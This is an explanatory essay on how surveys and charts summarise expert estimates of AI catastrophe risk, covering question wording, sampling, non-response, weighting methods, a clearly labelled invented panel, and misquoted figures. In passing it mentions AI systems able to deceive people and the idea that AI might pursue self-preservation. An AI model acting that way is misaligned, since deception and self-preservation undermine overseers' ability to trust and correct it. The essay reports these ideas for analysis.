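# Summarising expert opinion on AI risk: weighting by credibility, audience and votes

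## What a summary of expert opinion can measure

Researchers, company executives and commentators disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe for humanity. Many surveys, websites and news reports try to summarise what the experts among them believe in one figure, chart or ranking. Whoever makes such a summary has to choose a question, choose whose answers to include, record what they believe, and decide how much weight to give each answer.

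Estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe range from zero to almost 100%. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put it at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, thinks catastrophe is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Elon Musk (around 20%), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (10 to 25%) and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton (10 to 20%) fall in between. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists the investor Marc Andreessen at zero.

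P(doom) is the informal name for a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, and people often give it without a definition or a date. Some mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of human control, so published lists of p(doom) figures mix answers to different questions. Different definitions probably explain only part of the spread, because people who answer the same question also give widely different figures. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, cites a December 2024 survey of researchers in which the middle half of the answers ran from 1% to 25%, with some as high as 100%, and asks what a non-expert should do with such numbers.

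That question became pressing in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a post accusing AI companies of gambling with people's lives, and Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team there, added that he puts the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) that lawmakers, investors and millions of ordinary people were suddenly asking about a subject specialists had long discussed among themselves. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2025) gives several reasons for merging conflicting opinions into one: to brief a policymaker, to revise one's own view, or to act on behalf of a group. It also concludes that no single method suits every occasion. For AI risk, the choice of method depends mainly on which of three aims the summary serves.

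### Describing a group, estimating the risk, showing what the public hears

A summary can accurately describe what a defined group believes, even where the group is wrong about AI. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the 1,321 who answered a question about AI causing extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% for nearly the same question, which the organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience beforehand. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* (2026) reports a median of 25% and a mean of 34.1% among 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk, for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 from any cause. These figures can all be correct, because they describe different people, asked at different times and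 in slightly different words.

A description of people's answers can be accurate but carry the wrong label. One reader of the safety leaders' results objected that the organisers had partly invited people who already shared a cluster of views, and guessed that this cluster makes up about 30% of thinking on the subject. If that is right, the 25% describes the people who answered but not "AI safety leaders" in general.

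Equal weights are the natural choice for describing a group's opinion, because everyone in the group is equally a member. The exception is when the sample's make-up differs from the group's. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, about two-thirds of them academics and under a tenth safety researchers. Respondents rated the statement that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The whole sample averaged 3.13, slightly on the side of agreement. Academics averaged 3.27, industry staff 3.57 and safety researchers 1.57. Weighting those three occupations equally lowers the average to 2.80, slightly on the side of disagreement. Which figure is better depends on the population the sample is meant to represent.

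When the aim is to estimate the risk itself, expert opinions serve as evidence about the world, and good judges should count for more than bad ones, however many bad ones there are. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) is an unusually pure example of this approach. The institute asked four leading AI models for the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. The median was 0.47% by 2030 and 6% by 2050. Human experts on the institute's own panel had given 0.3% and 2% to a similar question. The four models don't represent any population of experts, and the institute doesn't claim that they do. It justifies using them on grounds of accuracy, because in July 2026 a model matched superforecasters (generalists with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments) on the institute's forecasting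 benchmark.

Several critics think nobody can estimate the risk of human extinction from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can persuade a sceptic only with past cases, a trusted theory or personal judgement. Insurers use past cases to price car accidents, but nothing resembling extinction by AI has ever happened. Asteroid forecasts rest on a trusted theory, but no comparable theory of AI exists. That leaves personal judgement, which they consider too weak a basis for costly public policy. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, adds that merging many experts' guesses only yields "a single baseless number". Hinton, whose figure appears on most of the lists, has called such estimates wild guesses.

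This criticism is serious for anyone who presents an average p(doom) as a measured risk. It has much less force against a description of expert opinion, because a median answer of 5% is a fact about researchers, whatever the 5% rests on. Those who treat the average as an estimate of risk also have a partial reply. As Harford (2026) points out in *The problem with P(doom)*, the usual test of a forecaster is to set a deadline and wait, which doesn't work for human extinction, but smaller disasters are observable and may carry information about larger ones. The Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts of this kind in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The median expert gives a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gives 70%. These forecasts can eventually be checked, but it is much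 harder to establish whether the same people are also good judges of extinction risk.

A summary can also show which views reach the public. Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, while Field's 111 respondents answered in private, so an accurate summary of what people hear about AI risk has to give Coxon far more weight than all the respondents combined. Weighting by audience does this, but it is a poor guide to accuracy, partly because people make forecasts for reasons other than being right. Harford mentions small talk, attention and reputation, and describes Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster whose methods had mediocre results but who prospered by advertising the forecasts that had come true.

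### The weighted average

A position is a person's recorded belief about a stated question, given as a probability or as an answer such as "agree" or "disagree". A weight is the share of the summary that one person's position receives, and the weights add up to one. The simplest way to combine probabilities is the weighted average, which is the sum of each person's probability multiplied by that person's weight.

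summary = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ, where w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ = 1

*Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) uses a panel of three climate experts who give probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 that the world will warm by more than one degree within 20 years. With equal weights of one third, the panel's weighted average is 0.5. If the first expert instead receives a weight of 0.8 and the other two receive 0.1 each, the average becomes 0.24 + 0.05 + 0.07 = 0.36.

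Whether 0.36 is a better figure than 0.5 depends on why the first expert has a weight of 0.8. If the reason is a far better forecasting record, 0.36 may well be the better estimate of the chance of warming. If the reason is only that the first expert gets 80% of the press coverage, 0.36 is a fair picture of what newspaper readers encounter, but it is no evidence about the climate. It doesn't describe what the panel as a whole believes in either case. Because the arithmetic is the same, readers can't tell from the result alone what it measures. Dietrich and List draw a similar distinction between tracking the truth, which favours giving more weight to the more competent, and representing people fairly, which may call for equal weights.

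The weights in common use fall into three families:

- Credential weights follow signs of standing such as citations, a post held or nomination by peers.
- Performance weights follow how well a person answered test questions whose answers are known.
- Reach weights follow the size of a person's audience, such as followers or media mentions.

A popularity score based on other people's votes, likes or signatures can also serve as a weight. Whichever score is used, a person's weight is their raw score divided by the total for everyone, so someone with 300 of a panel's 1,000 citations gets a weight of 0.3.

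In a weighted average of expert opinion, each person's weight has to stay the same across related questions. If a biologist gets more weight on engineered pandemics and a computer scientist gets more on loss of control, the resulting probabilities may be inconsistent. Suppose one person gives catastrophe a 10% chance and another gives it 50%. If the first alone decides the probability of catastrophe and the second alone decides the probability of no catastrophe, the results are 10% and 50%, which add up to 60% instead of 100%.

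The other limit of a weighted average is that it can't combine evidence that people hold separately. Suppose that two people both started at 5%, and each then found independent evidence that raised their estimate to 20%. By the ordinary rules of probability, someone with both pieces of evidence should be at about 54%, but every weighted average of 20% and 20% is 20%. For reasons like this, Dietrich and List hold that averaging is defensible as a fair procedure but not as a way to track the truth, even if more competent people get more weight. The median and other methods have their own strengths and weaknesses, but the weighted average is the easiest to follow because readers can see how much each person contributes to the total.

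### How many voices a summary contains

A summary may name hundreds of people and still depend on two or three. The effective number of voices measures this concentration. When the weights add up to 1, it is one divided by the sum of their squares, which gives the number of equally weighted people who would produce the same concentration. For two people with weights of 0.5 each, the squares add up to 0.5 and the effective number is 2. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the sum is 0.82 and the effective number is about 1.2, so the second person has little influence.

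The measure depends only on the weights. A summary that tracks accuracy may rightly rely on a few excellent judges, so a low number is not a fault in itself. A high number doesn't guarantee that the opinions are independent. If a hundred people formed their views from the same few memos, they still count as a hundred, though they may add little to what the memo writers believe.

### An invented panel of eight

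The eight people below and all the figures about them are imaginary. Each person has estimated how likely AI is to cause human extinction, or humanity's permanent and severe disempowerment, by 2100. The h-index is a common measure of a researcher's standing. A person with an h-index of 30 has written 30 papers with at least 30 citations each.

**The eight-person panel (all figures invented)**

| Person | Probability (%) | h-index | AI safety papers | Followers (thousands) | Test-based weight (tenths) | Votes, safety forum | Votes, machine-learning forum |
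|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 150 | 0 | 900 | 0 | 10 | 90 |
| B | 1 | 60 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 15 | 60 |
| C | 2 | 40 | 1 | 20 | 0 | 10 | 50 |
| D | 5 | 30 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 25 | 40 |
| E | 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 40 | 30 |
| F | 20 | 180 | 12 | 600 | 1 | 60 | 20 |
| G | 50 | 12 | 15 | 13 | 0 | 90 | 8 |
| H | 95 | 8 | 10 | 250 | 0 | 50 | 2 |
| Total | 183.1 | 500 | 50 | 1,800 | 10 | 300 | 300 |

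The panel is artificial, but its more worried members have mostly written more about AI safety, which roughly matches Field's finding that the least concerned experts were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts. Members with large followings disagree widely: A puts the risk at 0.1%, F at 20% and H at 95%.

With equal weights, each person's weight is one eighth, the effective number of voices is 8, and the average is 183.1 ÷ 8, or 22.9%. This is the baseline for judging any other weighting of the panel. Six of the eight people gave figures below the average, and together they contribute less than 5 of the 22.9 percentage points. H contributes 11.9 and G contributes 6.3.

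The exact mean belief of these eight people is 22.9%. Treating that figure as an estimate of the risk assumes that all eight are equally good judges, and the test-based weights in the table give some reason to doubt that. The mean also does not measure what the public hears, because A and F together have 1.5 million of the panel's 1.8 million followers.

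## Choosing the question and the experts

Much of the weighting in a summary happens when the organisers choose the question and the experts, before anyone calculates a weight. People they don't invite have a weight of zero, and so do beliefs that the question doesn't let anyone express. This weighting is easy to overlook in a survey that counts every answer equally, because the survey seems unweighted.

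The eight-person panel shows how much the choice of people can change a result. Suppose four organisers ask the panel the same question and take a plain average, but each uses a different rule for who counts as an expert.

**Four entry rules for the eight-person panel (all figures invented)**

| Who counts as an expert | Members | Mean (%) | Median (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | A to H | 22.9 | 7.5 |
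| At least one AI safety paper | C to H | 30.3 | 15 |
| At least ten AI safety papers | E to H | 43.8 | 35 |
| An h-index of 30 or more | A, B, C, D, F | 5.6 | 2 |

The highest mean is nearly eight times the lowest, although no one's estimate has changed and each mean weights its group's members equally. Each rule is defensible, because people who have written about AI safety know the arguments and those with a high h-index know the field. But a reader who sees only "experts put the risk at 5.6%" can't tell that the rule excluded E, G and H.

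### Asking for a probability or asking for a worry

In October 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran the best-known survey of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that 2,778 people took part, or 15% of those the group could reach. All of them had published in 2022 at one of six leading venues for AI research. The group gave nearly every respondent one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random.

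**Three wordings in the AI Impacts survey**

| Event | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

A minority of very high answers pulled the mean for the general wording up to 16.2%.

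The median probability for extinction through loss of control was 10%, twice the 5% for extinction by AI in general. Nobody can consistently think the first more likely, since losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. But different people answered each wording, so no individual contradicted themselves. The answers also differed less than the medians suggest. The share of people who gave at least 10% was 47% for the general question and 51% for loss of control, and because answers bunch on round numbers, that small difference was enough to double the median.

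Everyone in the survey also answered a broader question, in which they assumed that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and divided 100% among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad ("e.g. human extinction"). The median for extremely bad outcomes was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%. The format may explain part of the difference, since people dividing 100% among five outcomes have to consider the good ones too.

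Several researchers objected to the survey's approach. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, complains that many of the questions take the perspective of people who already fear extinction, and that some require respondents to assume machines that outperform humans. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and later regretted it, because the questions named no mechanism by which AI would cause extinction. Dietterich's point about assumptions applies to the question with five outcomes. It applies less to the extinction questions, because a researcher who thinks such machines are impossible can answer 0%. Van Erven's objection applies to all of these questions. A 5% answer might refer to a machine takeover, an engineered virus or a slow loss of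 human influence, and the survey results don't show which.

Wording had large effects elsewhere in the survey. Respondents as a group gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to outperform humans at every task by 2047, but put the date for every occupation at 2116, although occupations consist of tasks. The effect was even larger in an earlier experiment on extinction risk, where members of the public gave probabilities nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning. In *FAQ*, a reply to critics of the AI Impacts survey, Grace doubts that such an effect explains the 5% median, because someone who really means one in a million would round to 0% or 1%. That is a good argument against an error of that size, but given the wording effects, the difference between 5% and 10% still means little.

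A team at University College London (UCL) distrusted forecasting questions altogether and asked an open one instead. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) describes a survey from the summer of 2024 in which AI researchers wrote down the one thing that most worried them about AI. Of 3,718 answers, 3.4% named existential risk. The most common answers were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a popular account of the same results, Karanam answers the title question with "Our survey suggests not".

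The 3.4% is the share of researchers for whom existential risk is the *greatest* worry, so it doesn't support that answer. A researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about fraud or propaganda, which are already happening. AI Impacts' respondents show the same combination. Of 11 scenarios, the spread of false information worried them most, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, but their median probability of extinction or disempowerment was still 5%. If only H on the eight-person panel named extinction as the greatest worry, the result of the open question would be 12.5%, although five of the eight put the probability of extinction at 5% or more.

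The 3.4% also depends on how the UCL team sorted the answers. The team used 51 categories and assigned each answer to up to three. "Alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), unspecified "safety" (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) are all separate from existential risk. Merging these four with existential risk would give a share between 4% and 12%, depending on how many answers fall into more than one category. Worries about how people use AI, which the team also split up, would still be well ahead, at nearly 25% of answers together.

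A probability question makes everyone consider extinction, including people who would never have raised it, and doesn't measure how they rank it against other concerns. An open question about the greatest worry gives no weight to any concern below first place. The UCL result is therefore a better guide to researchers' priorities than the AI Impacts result, which better measures how likely they think extinction is.

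### What counts as a catastrophe

Two expert panels in 2026 were asked about catastrophe by 2030, and their answers differ by a factor of more than 20. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study that MIT published in June. In a Delphi study, experts give anonymous ratings over several rounds and can revise them after seeing one another's answers and reasons. The 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk, each rating the ones they had expertise in. They gave the highest probability of catastrophe to "dangerous capabilities", a category that includes AI systems able to deceive people or design weapons.

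The other panel is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. In the ninth wave, from May to June 2026, the institute asked panelists for separate forecasts under slow and rapid AI progress by 2030.

**Definitions and results**

| Source | What counts | By | Experts' answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | Dangerous capabilities cause more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to society | 2030 | Mean 21.5% |
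| Forecasting Research Institute | AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2030 | Median 0.08% (slow progress) or 1% (rapid progress) |
| Forecasting Research Institute | An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 2050 | Median 62% |

A tenth of humanity is more than 800 million people, so LEAP's definition of a catastrophe requires about 800 times as many deaths as MIT's. MIT's financial threshold matters even more, because it lets an event count as a catastrophe without killing anyone. For comparison, Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025.

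LEAP's smaller harm event has the same $100 billion threshold, and the two panels' estimates for it are much closer. The median LEAP expert gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens at all, will happen by 2031. Multiplying this by the 62% gives roughly 15%, not far from MIT's 21.5%. This is only a rough check, since the panels also differ in their members, their scenarios and their use of means or medians, but it suggests that most of the apparent disagreement about "catastrophe" comes from the definition.

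MIT's threshold also combines harms of different severity. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that permanent authoritarian rule, one of their examples of catastrophic damage to society, may be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. Experts who imagined different harms gave answers on different scales, which can't be seen from the average.

The MIT study's headline finding was that 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody takes further precautions. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining these probabilities, for instance by treating the 18 risks as independent 10% chances, which would give an 85% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁸) of at least one catastrophe. They never asked the experts for a combined probability, and the risks probably overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon belongs to two of the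 categories. The estimates also depend on which precautions the experts assumed. Under "pragmatic" precautions, which the study left each expert to imagine, the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%.

### When experts predict one another's answers

One LEAP result was also reported as the answer to a question the experts had not been asked. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute's white paper on the project, describes slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. The institute wanted questions it could later score, and nobody can score "progress will be rapid" objectively. So it asked panellists to predict what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. On average, the experts predicted 23% for the rapid scenario. The white paper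 and the forum post that announced it, the institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), reported that the average expert saw a 23% *chance* of rapid progress.

Yarrow Bouchard, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the mismatch. titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, then worked out what had gone wrong. The white paper had treated three questions as one:

- How likely is rapid progress?
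- How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice?
- What share of the panel will choose "rapid"?

The institute asked about the share. A footnote described this as a question about the probability of the panel's choice, and the main text presented the answers as the probability of rapid progress.

The difference can be large. Take an expert who thinks that rapid progress has a 23% chance. The expert expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it by mistake or from enthusiasm if it doesn't. The best prediction of the share is then:

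0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% = 35%

The published figure is hard to interpret, as running the same calculation backwards shows. Under those assumptions about the panel, an expert who answers 23% believes the chance of rapid progress is below 5%. An expert would give the same number for both questions only if they expected the panel to be unanimous and correct. The institute didn't ask what panellists assumed about one another, so nobody can recover their beliefs from their answers.

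It is also unclear which question the panellists answered. At least one superforecaster on the panel admitted to misreading the question, and the scenarios ran to more than three pages with no reminder of it at the end. Panellists were also choosing the *best match* among three descriptions, so they could choose "rapid" for a world that falls well short of the rapid scenario, as long as the moderate one fits even worse.

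The institute corrected the text, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. It defended the design by saying that forecasts about the panel can be scored, and added that the report's main findings also rest on other evidence. Both points are reasonable, and the mistake affected one of the 18 questions, but that question was the closest to what most readers wanted to know. titotal suggests also asking experts how likely they think the rapid scenario is, even though nobody can score the answer, and keeping the question about the panel as a test of forecasting skill.

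### Who is on the list

A sampling frame is the list of people from which a survey or panel draws its experts. AI Impacts used people who had published at six venues, so anyone can check who was on its list, but the list leaves out whole fields. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out to Scientific American that the venues did not include the main conferences on AI ethics. Researchers who study the harms AI does today therefore had little say on how much concern future harms deserve.

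The UCL team compiled a broader list of 165,226 people with AI-related papers on the preprint site arXiv, including social scientists who study AI and scientists from other fields who use it. This added more points of view, but also more people who have never worked on the most advanced systems. About 77% of the respondents worked at universities or research organisations. Both lists include only people who have published, so they miss people at AI companies whose work stays secret. O'Donovan and colleagues expect this problem to grow as research moves into companies. The gap matters most for questions about how capable AI will soon be, because those employees have seen models that outsiders haven't.

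Organisers who assemble a panel by hand can include such people, but they also decide how many of each kind to have. The Delphi panel in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* included risk managers from banks and other large companies, staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, professors, and government policymakers. For a LEAP survey in August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) counted 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. If every answer counts equally, think tank researchers have 35% of the weight and computer scientists 23%. These shares follow from how many people of each kind the institute recruited, not from anything about the risk of AI.

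Whether economists should have a fifth of the weight depends on the question. They are well placed to judge how quickly firms will adopt AI or what will happen to wages, but their training gives them no obvious advantage in judging whether engineers can keep control of a highly capable system. A panel that answers many questions, as LEAP does, can't have the ideal members for all of them, which is a good reason to publish results by profession.

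Panels of safety specialists have the opposite problem. Their members know the arguments about extinction best, but most of them chose the field because they found those arguments convincing. The views of laboratory staff are even harder to characterise. In Field's 2025 survey, people in industry were more inclined than academics to say that others overstate catastrophic risks. But when Field interviewed 25 researchers for a study published in 2026, academics were more sceptical than staff of the leading laboratories that AI progress could become explosive. The two results are compatible because "industry" includes people who build recommendation systems for shops, and their opinions are a poor substitute for those of people who train the most advanced models.

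### Does knowledge cause concern?

In Field's 2025 survey, respondents who were less familiar with AI safety concepts tended to be less concerned. Only 21% of all respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as preserving themselves. The AI Impacts survey by Grace and colleagues shows a similar but weaker pattern. The median extinction probability was 9% among people who had thought a lot about the subject and 5% among those who had thought about it little.

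One reading is that learning about AI risk makes researchers more concerned. Some may dismiss the risk because they have only met a crude version of the argument, and would take it more seriously if they knew the better one. If so, a panel that aims to estimate the risk should favour people who know the subject, and a survey of AI researchers in general will underestimate it.

The other explanation is that concern leads people to study the subject. Someone who thinks extinction by AI is absurd has little reason to learn the vocabulary, just as most people who read a lot about astrology already believe in it. In that case, familiarity is a sign of prior belief and only weak evidence of good judgement. Grace and colleagues mention that this could explain their own result.

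People who expect AI to become very powerful have more reason to read about safety and more reason to worry, so this expectation could explain why the two go together. The UCL survey offers some support for this. About 5% of researchers who thought that artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human-level ability across most tasks) was inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. If this explanation is right, the main dispute is about how capable AI will become, and familiarity with safety concepts is mostly a by-product of people's views on that question.

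These surveys can't settle the matter, because they asked each person only once. To separate the explanations, someone would have to record researchers' estimates, have a random half of them study the arguments, and ask again. A rise in concern would not prove that the arguments are sound, since people can also find bad arguments persuasive. Until there is better evidence, the safest course is to report familiar and unfamiliar experts separately. In the AI Impacts survey, the gap is small (9% against 5%), so the choice of which experts to count makes little difference. On the eight-person panel, that choice moves the mean from 22.9% to 43.8%, so it would be misleading not to disclose it.

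### Who replies

A perfect list is of limited use if most of the people on it ignore the invitation. Let r be the response rate. The error that non-response adds to a mean is:

respondents' mean − everyone's mean = (1 − r) × (respondents' mean − non-respondents' mean)

With a response rate of 15%, the error in the mean is 85% of the difference between the mean answers of people who replied and those who didn't. A low response rate therefore doesn't bias the mean if both groups have the same average. If AI Impacts' non-respondents would have averaged 10% on the general extinction question, for example, the mean for everyone would be 10.9% instead of 16.2%. On the eight-person panel, if the organisers invited everyone but A and B didn't reply, the mean would be 30.3%, the same as if the organisers had required a safety paper.

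AI Impacts tried hard to avoid this. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people couldn't easily decide whether to take part based on their views about extinction. The group offered respondents $50 each and sent at least four reminders. About 95% of those who began the survey finished it. Grace calculates that even if those who didn't finish were the least worried, the median would stay at 5%.

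That reasoning deals with people who dropped out, but not with the 85% who never took part. If they would all have answered zero, the true median would be zero, though nobody thinks that likely. In the survey, 57.8% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of at least 5%. The median for all the researchers would fall below 5% if fewer than about 49% of non-respondents gave that answer. A gap of nine points is plausible, because the share was only 48% among respondents with 20 or more years in their field. The claim that the median researcher gives at least 5% is therefore less secure than the 2,778 replies suggest. It is much safer to say that about a third of all the researchers would put the chance at 5% or more, since that holds even if only 30% of non-respondents would.

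The group also compared random samples of people who did and didn't reply. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average person contacted, which fits Mitchell's guess that busy senior people ignore such emails. But answers varied little with citation count, so this probably had little effect on the result. Researchers in Asia were also less likely to reply. People who had studied there gave a higher median probability of extinction, 10% against 5% for those from North America and Europe, so the lower response rate in Asia may have made the result slightly too low.

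There is little evidence that activists produced the result. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and those who had thought about them little or very little still gave a median of 5%. Some sceptics did stay away on principle, including Dietterich, who declined after reading the questions. Two of the 12 non-respondents who gave reasons in a later round said they wanted to prevent what they saw as the harmful effects of such research, but 12 people are far too few to estimate how common this is.

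Self-selection is a bigger concern when people know the topic in advance and have to give it a lot of time. A researcher who agrees to three rounds of questions about AI risk probably thinks the topic deserves the effort. Social ties can have a similar effect. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest, 42% of the domain experts had attended meetups of effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity. That makes the group a poor sample of experts in general, though its forecasts may still be right.

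Money can affect both who takes part and what they say. Employees with shares in an AI company gain if regulation is relaxed, but they may also gain if investors believe the technology is powerful enough to be dangerous. Safety researchers often depend on funders who take the risk seriously. The direction of the bias is therefore hard to guess, but its effect on views about extinction seems small. Academics and industry staff in the AI Impacts survey both gave a median extinction risk of 5%, and Karanam found that about the same share of each group named existential risk as their main worry. Industry staff did agree more often that the public worries too much about AI, an opinion that a commercial interest might encourage.

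Critics have also questioned the interests of those who pay for surveys. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on existential risk, paid for the AI Impacts survey. Grace replies that money for this kind of work is easy to find, so there is little reason to please any one funder, and that much of the survey's funding went to paying respondents in order to reduce bias. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the MIT study and reviewed its design, but had no influence on the analysis. A funder's influence is most likely to show in the choice of questions, which readers can judge for themselves because both teams published their questions.

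Small polls also have more random sampling error. The news site Cybernews's poll of October 2026 had 103 respondents. Even if they were a random sample, a result near 50% would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so 55% agreement would not show that most researchers agree. With 2,778 respondents, the margin would be about two points. These margins don't account for whom the pollsters contacted or who chose to reply, and a headline about what "researchers" believe depends mainly on those two things.

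### Checks before accepting a panel

- **Read the question as respondents saw it.** Note the outcome, the cause, the deadline and anything that respondents had to assume, and then see whether the headline answers the same question. If the question asked for a share of people or a greatest worry, the result is not a probability of catastrophe.
- **Find the number of people who answered that question.** The AI Impacts survey had 2,778 respondents, but only 655 of them saw the wording with a 100-year limit.
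- **Name a group that could not have been invited.** If its members would probably have given much higher or lower answers, the result describes a narrower population than "experts".
- **Recalculate the response rate.** O’Donovan and colleagues give 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the UCL survey. The 4,260 responses that they analysed come to 4.3% of the 99,516 people invited.
- **Work out how different the non-respondents would need to be to overturn the headline.** If a modest difference would do it, the organisers need evidence that the two groups are alike.
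- **Compare the results by profession, employer and familiarity with the subject.** If giving each group an equal share changes the conclusion, the mix of people is doing much of the work, and the organisers should explain why they chose it.

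## Recording what each person believes

The organisers of a summary can get each person's answer to their question by asking, by quoting something the person has said in public, or by inferring it from the person's other statements. Collections of famous people's views mostly rely on quotation and inference, because chief executives and Nobel laureates seldom fill in questionnaires. An answer that an editor or a language model infers is called an imputed position. It deserves less trust than the person's own answer, but many charts show both in the same way.

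Geoffrey Hinton's recorded view varies widely with the method used to record it. In a 2024 talk at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Hinton put the risk above 50% on his own impression and at 10–20% once he allowed for other people's views. Wikipedia's table of p(doom) figures has both numbers. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a companion page to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes only the higher one. AI Opinions, a site that opens with the question *What's the risk of AI causing human extinction?*, files Hinton under "little chance", based on a 2023 interview in which he called AI "definitely a threat to humanity's existence".

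Hinton's independent impression is better for averaging many people's positions, because his 10–20% figure already includes other people's opinions and the average would count them twice. The 10–20% figure is the right one for reporting his overall judgement.

### Asking the person

In 2023, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published AI Views Snapshots, a grid of about a dozen claims to which people can assign probabilities. Many of the claims concern "STEM+ AI", meaning AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists. Bensinger wanted people on Twitter to argue about specific claims instead of about who is a "doomer" or an "accelerationist".

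A fixed grid makes answers comparable, but people still read the claims differently. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, gave STEM+ AI a 99% chance of existing by 2035 and a 1% chance of existing by 2100. Another user asked whether this was a contradiction, but Tang meant that human scientists would improve so much that AI would no longer be better than the best of them. An editor who hadn't asked Tang might have "corrected" the answer. The claim that the first STEM+ AI will disempower humanity within three months depends on both how fast events move and whether the AI has harmful goals, so a low probability could reflect doubt about either.

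Interviewers can follow up on unclear answers. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts using a standard list of questions, to capture ideas too vague for a survey form. Some people write down their own beliefs. Scott Alexander published *My AI Opinions* on Astral Codex Ten after someone misinterpreted his. He defines artificial general intelligence as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Anyone quoting these figures can find the definition and dates in the same place.

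### Quoting a public statement

To code a quotation, an editor records who said it, where and when, the exact proposition, the time horizon, any conditions, the answer as the person gave it, who coded it, and how confident the coder is. Published lists contain errors in nearly all of these fields.

Compilations of expert estimates can name the wrong speaker or give the wrong figure. In 2026 a member of the Effective Altruism Forum compiled p(doom) figures with a search tool that covers 392 podcast episodes. The post credits Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, with an estimate of about 10%. Wikipedia's table attributes the same figure to Lex Fridman, citing the transcript of his 2025 interview with Pichai, so the post may have credited the guest with the interviewer's number. The post also puts the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo at around 20%, while Wikipedia has 70–80% from April 2025.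 *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* reports that in 2023 Kokotajlo called anyone below about 20% "very unreasonable", so the post's figure is probably a mistake.

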